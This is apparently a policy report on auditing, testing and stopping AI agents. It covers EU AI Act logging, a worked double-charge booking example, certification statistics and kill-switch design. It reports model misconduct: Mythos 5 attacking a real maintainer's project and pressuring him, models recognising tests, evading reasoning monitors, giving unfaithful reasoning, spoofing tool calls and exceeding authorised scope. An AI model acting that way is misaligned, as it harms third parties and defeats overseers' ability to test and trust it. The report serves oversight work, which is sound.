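Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 12. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Once the EU formally recognises the European standard, authorities will presume that companies following it comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

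The December 2025 draft of the international standard covers when to log, what to log and who may read the logs. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Logs would include errors, failed operations, retries, timestamps and, where privacy allows, user codes. The draft offers a sample data structure that companies can adapt but does not impose a fixed format, so two agents could both follow the standard and produce logs that no program could join automatically. US regulators had the same problem with exchanges' audit trails before the CAT.

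Guidance on agents has begun to mention the problem of joining records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says that companies' audit systems were not designed for agents that delegate to one another. One gap it names is non-repudiation, meaning proof of what a party did that the party cannot later deny. Singapore's framework for agentic AI lists traceability and auditability as requirements.

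*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* goes further, arguing that the AI Act makes reconstructing the chain of authorisation a legal obligation for high-risk agents. That is a generous reading, because Article 12 mentions neither permissions nor delegation, and a company could argue that a log without them was "appropriate" to its system's purpose.

### From agent identifiers to session logs

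Much of the research on this subject builds on work by Alan Chan and colleagues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who is using agents, where and for what. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the aircraft type. An investigator could use the identifier to find whom to contact after an incident. European algorithm tags are closer to the aircraft type, because they identify a program but not a single run of it.

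In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a detailed log format for agents that write software. Both work at JFrog, which sells software-development tools and would benefit from demand for such logs. Each run of an agent gets a session code, and an agent that starts a sub-agent can pass on its own code as the "parent session". Each tool call produces two records with a shared code, one before the call runs and one with its result. The format also records the model the agent requested separately from the model that answered, which would matter if a service switched to a newer version without notice.

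When the work is finished, the system signs a statement that names the accountable person and lists the sessions involved. For each session log, the statement includes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log's contents, which changes if anyone edits the log. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the signature can't show that the log was complete or true when the company signed it, and that it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the log.

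The parent session, the model and the code for the overall task are all optional in this format, so a company could leave out the fields an investigator would need to join two agents' logs or identify the model. Kainan and Hershman also don't report on the system in use, so nobody yet knows how often real logs would fail to link.

### A travel booking that goes wrong

Suppose Ana asks her assistant, run by Company A, to buy one return ticket to Lisbon for at most €400. The assistant passes the task to a travel agent program run by Company B. Ana's card is then charged €380 twice. The records below, which use invented codes, would let an investigator find out why.

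| No. | Time | Held by | Record | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Company A | Instruction: one return ticket, at most €400 | T1, A1 |
| 2 | 10:00:00 | Company A | Versions of the agent and the model | A1 |
| 3 | 10:00:05 | Company A | Delegation to Company B, with permission to charge up to €400 per payment | T1, A1, D1 |
| 4 | 10:00:06 | Company B | Task accepted; versions of the agent and the model | T1, D1, B1 |
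| 5 | 10:00:40 | Company B | Tool call: pay €380 | B1, P1 |
| 6 | 10:00:41 | Payment company | €380 charged | P1 |
| 7 | 10:01:10 | Company B | No reply to the payment request | B1, P1 |
| 8 | 10:01:12 | Company B | Tool call: pay €380 | B1, P2 |
| 9 | 10:01:13 | Payment company | €380 charged | P2 |
| 10 | 10:01:20 | Company B | Message to Company A: one ticket bought for €380 | D1, B1 |
| 11 | 10:01:21 | Company A | Message to Ana: one ticket bought for €380 | T1, A1 |

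The session code A1 links Company A's records, and B1 links Company B's. The delegation code D1 links the two companies' records, as a route code links two brokers' records in the CAT. P1 and P2 link Company B's requests to the charges. The task code T1 works like a CAT-Order-ID, except that it travels with the task from the start. Brokers resisted a code that travels this way in 2010 because of the burden, but companies building new agent software have fewer old systems to change.

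The joined records show that Company B's agent retried the payment without checking whether the first attempt had gone through, and that Company A had turned Ana's total limit into a limit per payment. Each company holds the evidence of its own fault, so each could truthfully blame the other using only its own log.

If Company B had not recorded D1 or T1, the two companies' logs would not be linked. Company A's log would end with one ticket for €380, and Company B's would contain two payments but not Ana's instruction. The investigator could still work backwards from Ana's card statement, but would have to ask the payment company who made the charges, then ask Company B who sent it the task.

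The log should also record any human involvement. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from nominal oversight. For example, if Company A had asked Ana to approve the permission in record 3, the log would need to include what she saw on the screen, since a box asking her to approve "up to €400" would have hidden the problem.

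### What carries over from trading, and what doesn't

The CAT's daisy chain would work for this booking because it only requires both sides of a handover to record the same code, which doesn't depend on anything specific to shares. The payment is the easiest part to trace because card payments already use standard messages and go through licensed companies.

Precise clocks matter less here than in share trading, because the events in Ana's booking are mostly seconds apart and the shared codes already link each charge to the request that led to it.

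The rest of the booking has no common message format. Exchange X can read Broker B's order to sell 30,000 shares from a few fixed fields, whereas one agent may delegate to another in a paragraph of ordinary English. A log could store the paragraph word for word, but software would still have to interpret it to detect that "at most €400" had become "up to €400 per payment". Important limits such as spending caps should therefore have their own fields, even if the rest of the message is free text.

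It is also not obvious who should report. Every CAT record comes from an exchange or a broker that regulators can fine, while Company B could be a two-person firm in a country with no logging rules. No central processor would notify Company B when its records failed to match Company A's. If Ana ran her assistant on her own laptop, nobody would have to file records 1 to 3. The CAT solves a similar problem with customers by making the first broker report on their behalf. Company B could do the same for Ana by recording exactly what it received from her agent.

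Task codes can also become ambiguous. For example, an agent may remember from an earlier conversation that Ana dislikes early flights and use this in a later booking. The log of that booking would be incomplete unless it recorded what the agent retrieved from memory. Trading has a related problem when brokers combine several customers' orders, which the CAT still can't always link.

### Is an agent's written reasoning reliable evidence?

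Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kainan and Hershman's format would log this text along with the tool calls. Suppose that, just before record 8, Company B's agent wrote, "The payment failed, so I will try again." That looks like an explanation of the double charge, and it's the kind of evidence of intent that the CAT lacks.

But a model's written reasoning can look complete and still leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

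Qi and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can make people trust a system too much. Monitoring can also distort the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect to be watched and behave differently otherwise. Training a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning might only teach it to make its reasoning look more innocent.

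Even a record of actions can mislead if the agent writes it. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face that found spoofed tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Software outside the agent's control, such as a proxy that every call must pass through, should therefore record tool calls. The payment company's record is better still, because Company B cannot edit it.

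Investigators should treat the agent's reasoning as a lead and test it. Record 7 supports the agent's explanation, since no reply had arrived when it tried again. A stronger test would rerun the same model version from the same point, with the reply missing in some runs and supplied in others. It would need many runs, because an agent can act differently each time. If the agent paid twice only when the reply was missing, its explanation would probably be right. The test also requires the old model, so a rule on keeping logs would be more useful if developers had to keep the models for just as long.

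### How much data would agents produce?

There is no public count of the events a general audit trail for agents would have to hold, so the estimate below is illustrative. It assumes 100 million tasks a day and 10 kilobytes of text per event, or roughly 1,500 words. The first column assumes 50 events per task, and the second assumes 1,000, which might suit long programming jobs.

| | 50 events per task | 1,000 events per task |
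|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 1.8 trillion | 36.5 trillion |
| Cost at the CAT's $1.60 per million events | $3 million | $58 million |
| Text a year | 18 petabytes | 365 petabytes |
| Cost of storing one year's text for a year, at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month | $4.4 million | $88 million |

The first column has about 1 per cent as many events as the CAT took in during 2024, but storage alone would cost more than the whole system would at the CAT's unit price. This is because an agent's event can include an entire email or web page, while a CAT event consists of short, mostly fixed fields. Screenshots would take up even more space.

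The CAT also spreads its fixed costs over far more events. A new database with 1.8 trillion events would still need security staff, software and a way to check incoming records. It would also need work that share orders don't, such as removing passwords and medical details from free text and reconciling logs in different formats. The $3 million includes none of this, nor the companies' own reporting costs. A realistic budget might be many times higher, but there is no good basis yet for estimating it.

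### Who should hold the logs?

Regulators could collect every log in a central database, let companies keep their logs and produce them on request, or require reports only after something goes wrong.

| | Central database | Companies hold logs | Reports after incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, because someone must copy, link and protect everything | Storage, plus staff to answer requests | Lowest |
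| Privacy | One store of what millions of people asked their agents to do | Data stays with companies that already have it | Regulators see only the incident |
| Speed | Fast once the records are linked | As fast as the slowest company | Slow if nobody notices the problem |
| Patterns across companies | Visible | Visible only if regulators know whom to ask | Mostly invisible |

The case for a central database is strongest where harm comes from many agents acting together, as in the flash crash. But such a database would threaten privacy much more than the CAT does, which people objected to because it could reveal which shares they bought. An assistant's logs could reveal their illnesses, debts and private letters. Removing names would help little, since the text often identifies the person.

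Reporting only after incidents takes little effort, and the AI Act already includes a version of it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, among others. But somebody has to notice the incident first, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack. Ana's €380 would probably never count as serious, even if the same fault had hit 50,000 other customers.

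Company-held logs are the best default, although blue sheets show how slow and inconsistent such a system can be. A rule for agents could avoid much of the delay and inconsistency by requiring shared task codes, a common format for the most important fields and a short deadline, perhaps one day, for serious incidents. Companies should also have to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they learn of an incident, so that evidence isn't deleted after six months.

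That leaves the risk that a company edits or deletes a log before handing it over. Companies could reduce this risk by sending an outside body a fingerprint of each task's log when the task ends. If a task code and fingerprint took up 200 bytes, 100 million tasks a day would produce about 7 terabytes a year, which would fit on one large hard drive. The outside body couldn't read Ana's instruction, but it could confirm that Company B's log was unchanged, or that a log had existed if Company B denied it. A company could still leave an event out before calculating the fingerprint. In Ana's case, the payment company's records would reveal a missing payment, but the omission of an event that no other company had recorded could go unnoticed.

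Regulators would also need a way to spot patterns across companies. Kurshan and colleagues propose that, in finance, regulators run their own software agents to analyse anonymised data from many firms, while each firm keeps control of its detailed records. This would be less intrusive than a full database, but anonymised data could hide that one customer was using agents at several firms. The SEC insisted on the CAT Customer ID for this reason. A central record is easier to justify for agents that move money than for agents in general, because payments already have a standard format and fraud often involves several companies.

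## Can an AI agent be tested and certified before it is deployed?

Companies can test an AI agent before they deploy it, but the results support only narrow claims. A certificate could truthfully state that one version of an agent, with certain tools, made no unauthorised payment in 3,000 trial tasks. The certificate couldn't show that the agent is safe in general, and it might be out of date after the agent's next update.

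### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk AI system is sold or used. In seven of the eight sensitive areas the Act lists, including education, employment and justice, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that the system complies. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the provider can also assess itself if it fully follows the EU's recognised standards. Otherwise it may need an outside examiner, called a notified body. AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside examiner. These rules start on the same postponed dates as the logging rules, in December 2027 and August 2028.

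The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it gives no figures. One provider of a recruitment agent could accept one serious error per 1,000 applications, while a rival accepted one per 100,000.

The Act also covers the models that agents run on. Since August 2025, developers of the largest models have had to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce and report serious risks. They don't need anyone's approval to release a model.

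The US has no equivalent law. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law and policy site Just Security points out that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would permit it. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

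Developers have had less choice than they would under a fully voluntary system. In June the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI confirmed it was limiting the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, because of government pressure.

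| Check | Covers | Who does it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | The complete system, if high-risk | Usually the provider | Yes, a system that fails can't lawfully go on sale |
| EU duties for the largest models | The model | The developer | Not in advance |
| US framework | The model | The government | Not formally |

These checks might not cover Ana's assistant from the previous section. The model's developer would have tested the model, but Company A adds its own instructions, tools and payment permissions. Unless the assistant counts as high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require Company A to test the combination. Both faults in Ana's booking involved permissions or payments, so a test of the model alone could easily have missed them.

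### How would the trading tests translate?

Each of the main tests for trading algorithms has a plausible equivalent for agents.

| Trading test | Equivalent for an agent | Does anyone do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Check how the agent handles each tool's replies, errors and delays | Some developers do, by choice |
| Separate environment | Give the agent fake accounts, money and websites | Yes, though not always securely |
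| Limited launch | Start with few users, few tools and low spending limits | Partly |
| Stress test | Add heavy demand, broken tools and hostile messages | Partly |
| Yearly validation | Review the whole agent at fixed dates and after major changes | Developers retest models, but no general rule covers agents |

A conformance test would probably have caught Ana's double payment. A tester could connect Company B's agent to a copy of the payment system, let the charge go through and withhold the reply. A sound agent would check whether it had already paid before trying again. This test is inexpensive to run, has a clear right answer and doesn't depend on any feature of financial markets. OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6 Astra model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a test with a broken search tool, but it examines the model, not the products other companies build on it.

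A test in July 2026 showed why agents should be tested in a separate environment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what models could do. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody suffered real-world harm. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber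 tests.

AI developers already release models in stages, but they tend to limit who can use a model rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go to a limited set of organisations first and to all paying ChatGPT users within days. RTS 6 requires a trading firm to cap the size and number of a new algorithm's orders. Company A could similarly give the assistant to 500 customers with a €50 spending limit and compare each payment with the customer's instruction. A few days with 500 customers would reveal common faults but probably not rare ones.

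A stress test for agents should focus less on volume than the trading version does. Twice the usual number of bookings might slow Company A's assistant, but a web page containing hidden instructions could make it send Ana's money to a thief. OpenAI tests its models against such attacks. A harder test would have many agents from different companies compete for the same tickets or react to the same false news, to look for harmful interactions.

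An annual review would be far too infrequent for these models. OpenAI published four safety documents in eleven weeks in 2026: the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 26 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November.

### Open-ended tasks

Unlike SLICER12, Ana's assistant may receive any sentence, email or web page. With ten tools and a five-step task, it could use the tools in 100,000 different sequences, not counting differences in what it might read along the way. Testers have to choose a sample of these cases, and their choice can change the result.

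OpenAI and UK AISI each tested whether models facing difficult tasks would act outside their permitted scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AISI figures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | 7% | 32% |

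The newer model looks much safer in OpenAI's test but much worse in UK AISI's. Both sets of figures can be correct because the tests used different scenarios and counted different actions. In 89 per cent of the UK runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real exercise. A customer who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion about which model to trust.

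A model can also pass a test for a bad reason. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the UK test, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. The reasoning of Opus 5, an Anthropic model, was mostly about harm or the limits of its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where an attack is easier. Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that they tested only cybersecurity exercises and have no evidence about other kinds of work.

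### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose Company A gives its assistant 3,000 trial tasks and finds no unauthorised payments. If the assistant has probability *p* of making an unauthorised payment on each task, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 tasks is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. At any higher failure rate, more than 95 per cent of such tests would produce at least one unauthorised payment. Statisticians therefore call 0.1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same bound.

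If customers give the assistant a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 unauthorised payments a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 test runs without a failure can't rule out a rate that high.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
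| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the trial tasks are a random sample of what customers will ask for, that the assistant doesn't change, that the tester notices every failure, and that the runs are independent. If Company A writes 100 tasks and repeats each one 30 times, it may learn little more from the 3,000 runs than it would from 100, because an assistant that handles a task correctly once will often do so again. With only 100 independent runs, the upper bound is about 3 per cent.

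Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in Järviniemi and colleagues' large test, which was built from 100 scenarios. But if only the scenarios count as independent, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent in similar situations.

Repeating a test also makes a lucky pass more likely. An assistant that fails on 0.1 per cent of tasks has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-run test by luck. If Company A took twenty fresh tests, making only trivial changes between them, the assistant would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. A certificate should therefore state how many times the company took the test.

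### When should a change trigger a new test?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. As with ESMA's definition of a material change, the provider will usually decide whether a change qualifies.

The rule would be easier to enforce if it listed specific triggers. The table suggests some for Ana's assistant.

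| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Company A corrects a spelling mistake on a screen | No new test |
| Company A rewrites the assistant's instructions | Repeat a standard set of tasks |
| Company A lets the assistant read email | Test the new tool, alone and with the existing tools |
| Company A raises the spending limit | Repeat the payment tests at the new limit |
| The developer replaces the model | Repeat the full test |
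| An airline redesigns its website | Repeat the booking tests if errors rise |

Company A doesn't control the last two changes and may not know about them. Its contract with the model's developer should require notice of a new version and let Company A keep using the old one while it tests the new one. No contract can cover every website the assistant might visit, so Company A would also have to watch for errors after launch.

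Small changes to an agent can add up, as they can with trading algorithms, so it should also undergo a full test at fixed intervals. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl reach a similar conclusion about trading systems that learn, and argue for combining rules that apply before and after deployment.

### When a model recognises the test

SLICER12 would behave differently in a test only if the data differed or somebody had programmed it to. A language model can work out from the details of a task that it is probably in a test, which can make it look more dangerous or safer than it is. It may do things it would avoid in real life because it treats its surroundings as simulated, or behave well because it recognises a test of its conduct.

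UK AISI's follow-up to the July incident had both problems. Its researchers ran eight models through the 100 scenarios, all simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. Among later Anthropic models, the figure was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the later models' reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the later models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

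OpenAI's models show a similar trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Testers often use that reasoning to judge whether a model has recognised a test, so they may find it harder to correct for such recognition in future.

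Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable alternative. The UK researchers recreated the moment before Mythos 5's attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With enough of this evidence, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task, so an examiner who relied on its answers would have passed a model that failed in practice. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

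Some of this behaviour can be tested more realistically. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a simulation based on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such a simulation should be harder to distinguish from ordinary work than an invented scenario. Company A could also compare its test results with the first weeks of real use. If the assistant made no unauthorised payments in the test but made one in every 500 real tasks, the test was unrepresentative.

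Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That is sensible because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated during the July incident. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

### TradeGauntlet: a test for trading agents

*TradeGauntlet* (November 2026) is a small example of how an agent test can work. It simulates a market for a single financial instrument, in which an agent trades under different controls. Each session can use the same underlying prices, so a tester can change one control and measure its effect.

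The study ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the agent made one decision per minute for 12 simulated minutes. Its task was either to buy a set quantity at a low price or to act as a market maker. Some agents also got a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Pre-trade controls, called gates in the study, could reject orders, and surveillance rules raised an alert if the trading resembled manipulation.

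Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves.

| Market-making sessions | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no reminder | 10 alerts in 30 | 0 in 30 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 in 30 | 0 in 30 |
| Haiku, with and without reminder | 3 in 240 | 0 in 480 |

The gates reject any order that would trade against one of the agent's own orders, so the alert could never go off. The zeros in the last column therefore aren't evidence that the agents had improved, and Sonnet still attempted 16 such orders. If Company A's payment software blocked duplicate charges, a test that counted only completed duplicates would have the same flaw. Testers should also count blocked attempts.

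The gates also reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15 per cent, mostly because they limited how many price levels it could quote at once. The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate but made Haiku trade less without any detectable benefit, so a safeguard that helps one model may not help another.

The study then used a search program to look for patterns of split orders that would profit from moving the price without setting off an alert. The surveillance rules flagged none of the 2,400 test sessions containing the patterns the program found. A machine-learning detector flagged all 2,400, but it had been trained on patterns of the same kind and wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. A fixed list of checks is therefore a weak basis for certifying an agent if somebody can practise passing them.

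*TradeGauntlet* states that passing its checks "is not a certification of compliance", and it acknowledges several limits. The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and the same team designed the strategies, the rules and the detectors. Both models came from one company, and 7 to 8 per cent of sessions were incomplete.

Comparing the two models cost only $18.60 in model fees, or about one cent per session. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $33. Long programming tasks would cost far more, and people still have to design the tasks and check the results. But for short tasks like Ana's booking, model fees are too low to justify skipping a retest.

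### Who should certify an agent?

The main argument for self-certification is speed. Company A knows its assistant best and could repeat an automated test within hours of each change, without waiting for an examiner. But it would have the same conflict of interest as a trading firm, and it would choose the tasks, the pass mark and which results to publish. Regulators could limit this conflict by requiring companies to register each test before running it and to disclose every attempt. *TradeGauntlet* fixed its methods in advance for a similar reason.

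Licensed outside assessors could use tasks the company hasn't seen and give rival agents the same test. Something like this already happens by agreement. The GPT-6 Astra card includes evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that the institute developed. A licence would need to cover security as well as skill, since the July incident happened during an outside assessor's test. Assessors may also need sensitive access, like that of UK AISI's researchers, who read the models' full reasoning and ran them with cyber safeguards off. An assessor chosen and paid by the company being tested would have a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should assign assessors or repeat some of their tests.

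Government approval is the only option that could reliably stop a dangerous release by an uncooperative developer. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order created the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The James Madison Institute opposes such a system, warning that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since 2024.

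The events of June support part of both arguments. The government was able to restrict models quickly, but nobody outside could check whether it had applied a consistent standard. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. There may also be constitutional limits. It is unclear whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, either way, any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

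Government approval of each agent would also be impractical, because thousands of companies can build different agents on one approved model. Government approval makes more sense for the few most capable models, with published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right to challenge those decisions in court. Outside assessors are better suited to agents that could do serious damage, such as those that move large sums or change software that many companies use. For an assistant with a €400 spending limit, self-certification with random checks should be enough if the certificate is specific. Company A's certificate might contain the following entries.

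| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2, with the exact model version |
| Tools and limits | Web search, calendar, and payments up to €400 per task |
| Test | 3,000 different travel bookings, including failed payments and hostile web pages |
| Result | No unauthorised payments, so a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on similar tasks |
| Blocked attempts | 7 |
| Earlier attempts | One, with 4 unauthorised payments |
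| Signs that the model recognised the test | In 2% of runs |
| Valid until | A new model, tool or spending limit, or six months |

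## Where could limits and a kill switch be applied to AI agents?

Almost every order on a US or European exchange passes through a broker-dealer or other member firm and then the exchange, and either can refuse it. Tasks given to AI agents follow no such fixed route. Ana's booking involved her assistant, Company B's travel agent program, a payment company and an airline, as well as the developers of the underlying models and the owners of the servers. Several of these could have refused part of the task, but none handled all of it.

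### Who could refuse an action?

| Gateway | What it can see | What it can stop | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model | The model's replies, for one customer or for all | The provider, for the model but usually not for products others build on it |
| Deployer | The user's instruction, the permissions and the tool calls | One action, one task or the whole agent | The company that runs the agent |
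| Cloud host | Who rents the servers and how heavily they use them | Everything on those servers | Mainly the host's customer |
| Payment network | Amount, payee, card and time | A payment | Licensed banks and payment companies |
| Service acted upon | The request it receives | That request, or the account behind it | The service, for its own systems |

A model provider has the widest reach, because thousands of companies may run agents on one model. But it sees only a request to pay €380, and may never learn whether the payment went through. It also has no control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that these may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. If a provider stopped its model because of a dangerous new ability, it might therefore contain that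 ability for less than a year.

The deployer is best placed to set most limits because it knows what the user asked for. Company A could have compared each payment with Ana's instruction, which neither the model provider nor the payment company had. If Ana ran the assistant on her own laptop, though, only she could set those limits.

A cloud host can do little except switch off a customer's servers. If it switched off Company B's, it would interrupt every other customer's booking and might make the logs harder to recover. A shutdown could still be worthwhile when nobody else will act. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh probably didn't want to be found, but if the agent ran on rented servers, the host could have stopped it without the operator's help.

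Payment networks are the closest match to brokers. They are licensed, use standard messages and have an obvious quantity to cap. Suppose Ana's bank had issued a card number for this booking alone, with a total limit of €400. The bank would have declined the second €380 charge, because the total would have reached €760. It wouldn't have needed to know about flights or which company had made a mistake. Comparing child orders with their parent order would have stopped Knight Capital's program in much the same way.

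A cap on payments does not stop an agent from emailing Ana's passport to the wrong company. Even for payments, Breeden says regulators and industry have yet to settle basic questions, including how a user consents to a series of transactions and who is liable for a mistaken one. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

The service that receives an agent's request can see exactly what the agent is trying to do there, and can often undo it. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted in July could refuse its malicious code, but the model also tried to pressure the maintainer, which shows that a gateway is weak when it relies on one person's judgment. A service may also not know it is dealing with an agent, as Amazon alleges happened with Perplexity's shopping agent.

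Limits can apply to actions as well as money. Company A could cap the emails its assistant sends in an hour, the files it deletes or the other agents it starts. None of those caps would stop a single disastrous email. For actions that are hard to undo, Company A could ask Ana to confirm, as a soft block does. But she might learn to click "yes" without reading, like the Citigroup trader who overrode 711 warnings.

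### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Suppose Ana presses a stop button at 10:01:05. The payment company has already charged her €380, but Company B's agent has had no reply and will try again at 10:01:12.

| Response | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Company A halts its assistant | The assistant does nothing more | Company B's agent still makes the second payment |
| Company A also tells Company B to stop | Company B's agent halts, if Company B acts within seven seconds | Ana has paid €380 and may have no ticket |
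| Ana's bank withdraws permission to charge the card | The second payment fails, whatever Company B does | The first payment stands |
| Company B or the bank refunds the first payment | Ana gets her money back | Any ticket already issued needs cancelling too |

The first two responses halt programs, while the third withdraws a credential, meaning a password, key or other permission that lets a program use an account. Withdrawing a credential is more reliable when the agent has delegated work to other agents, because Company A may not control those agents or even know about all of them. If an agent starts five others and each of those starts five more, a complete halt has to reach 31 programs, but withdrawing a payment permission they all share stops all of them from making payments.

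Withdrawing an agent's access code may not cut it off immediately, because some services accept a code until it expires without checking whether the issuer has withdrawn it. A code valid for an hour could keep working for most of that hour. Company A could instead issue permissions that last one minute and renew them while the task is going well. If it stopped renewing them, every agent further down the chain would lose access within a minute, including any the company had lost track of. But this wouldn't affect accounts that an agent had opened for itself, as Mythos 5 did.

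Undoing an action usually depends on someone else's cooperation. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, and an airline may refund a ticket, but nobody can make a recipient forget an email. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused testing of its most advanced model after finding that the model had breached Australia's public healthcare system. The pause could prevent further break-ins, but if the model had copied any data, the pause couldn't make that data private again.

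A delay can make a stop more useful. If Company A held every outgoing email for two minutes, Ana would have time to stop an email that she could not recall once it was sent. The same delay on a payment might make her miss the last cheap seat, so it makes more sense for payments that are unusually large or go to a new payee than for every purchase.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think that using it presents a serious risk.

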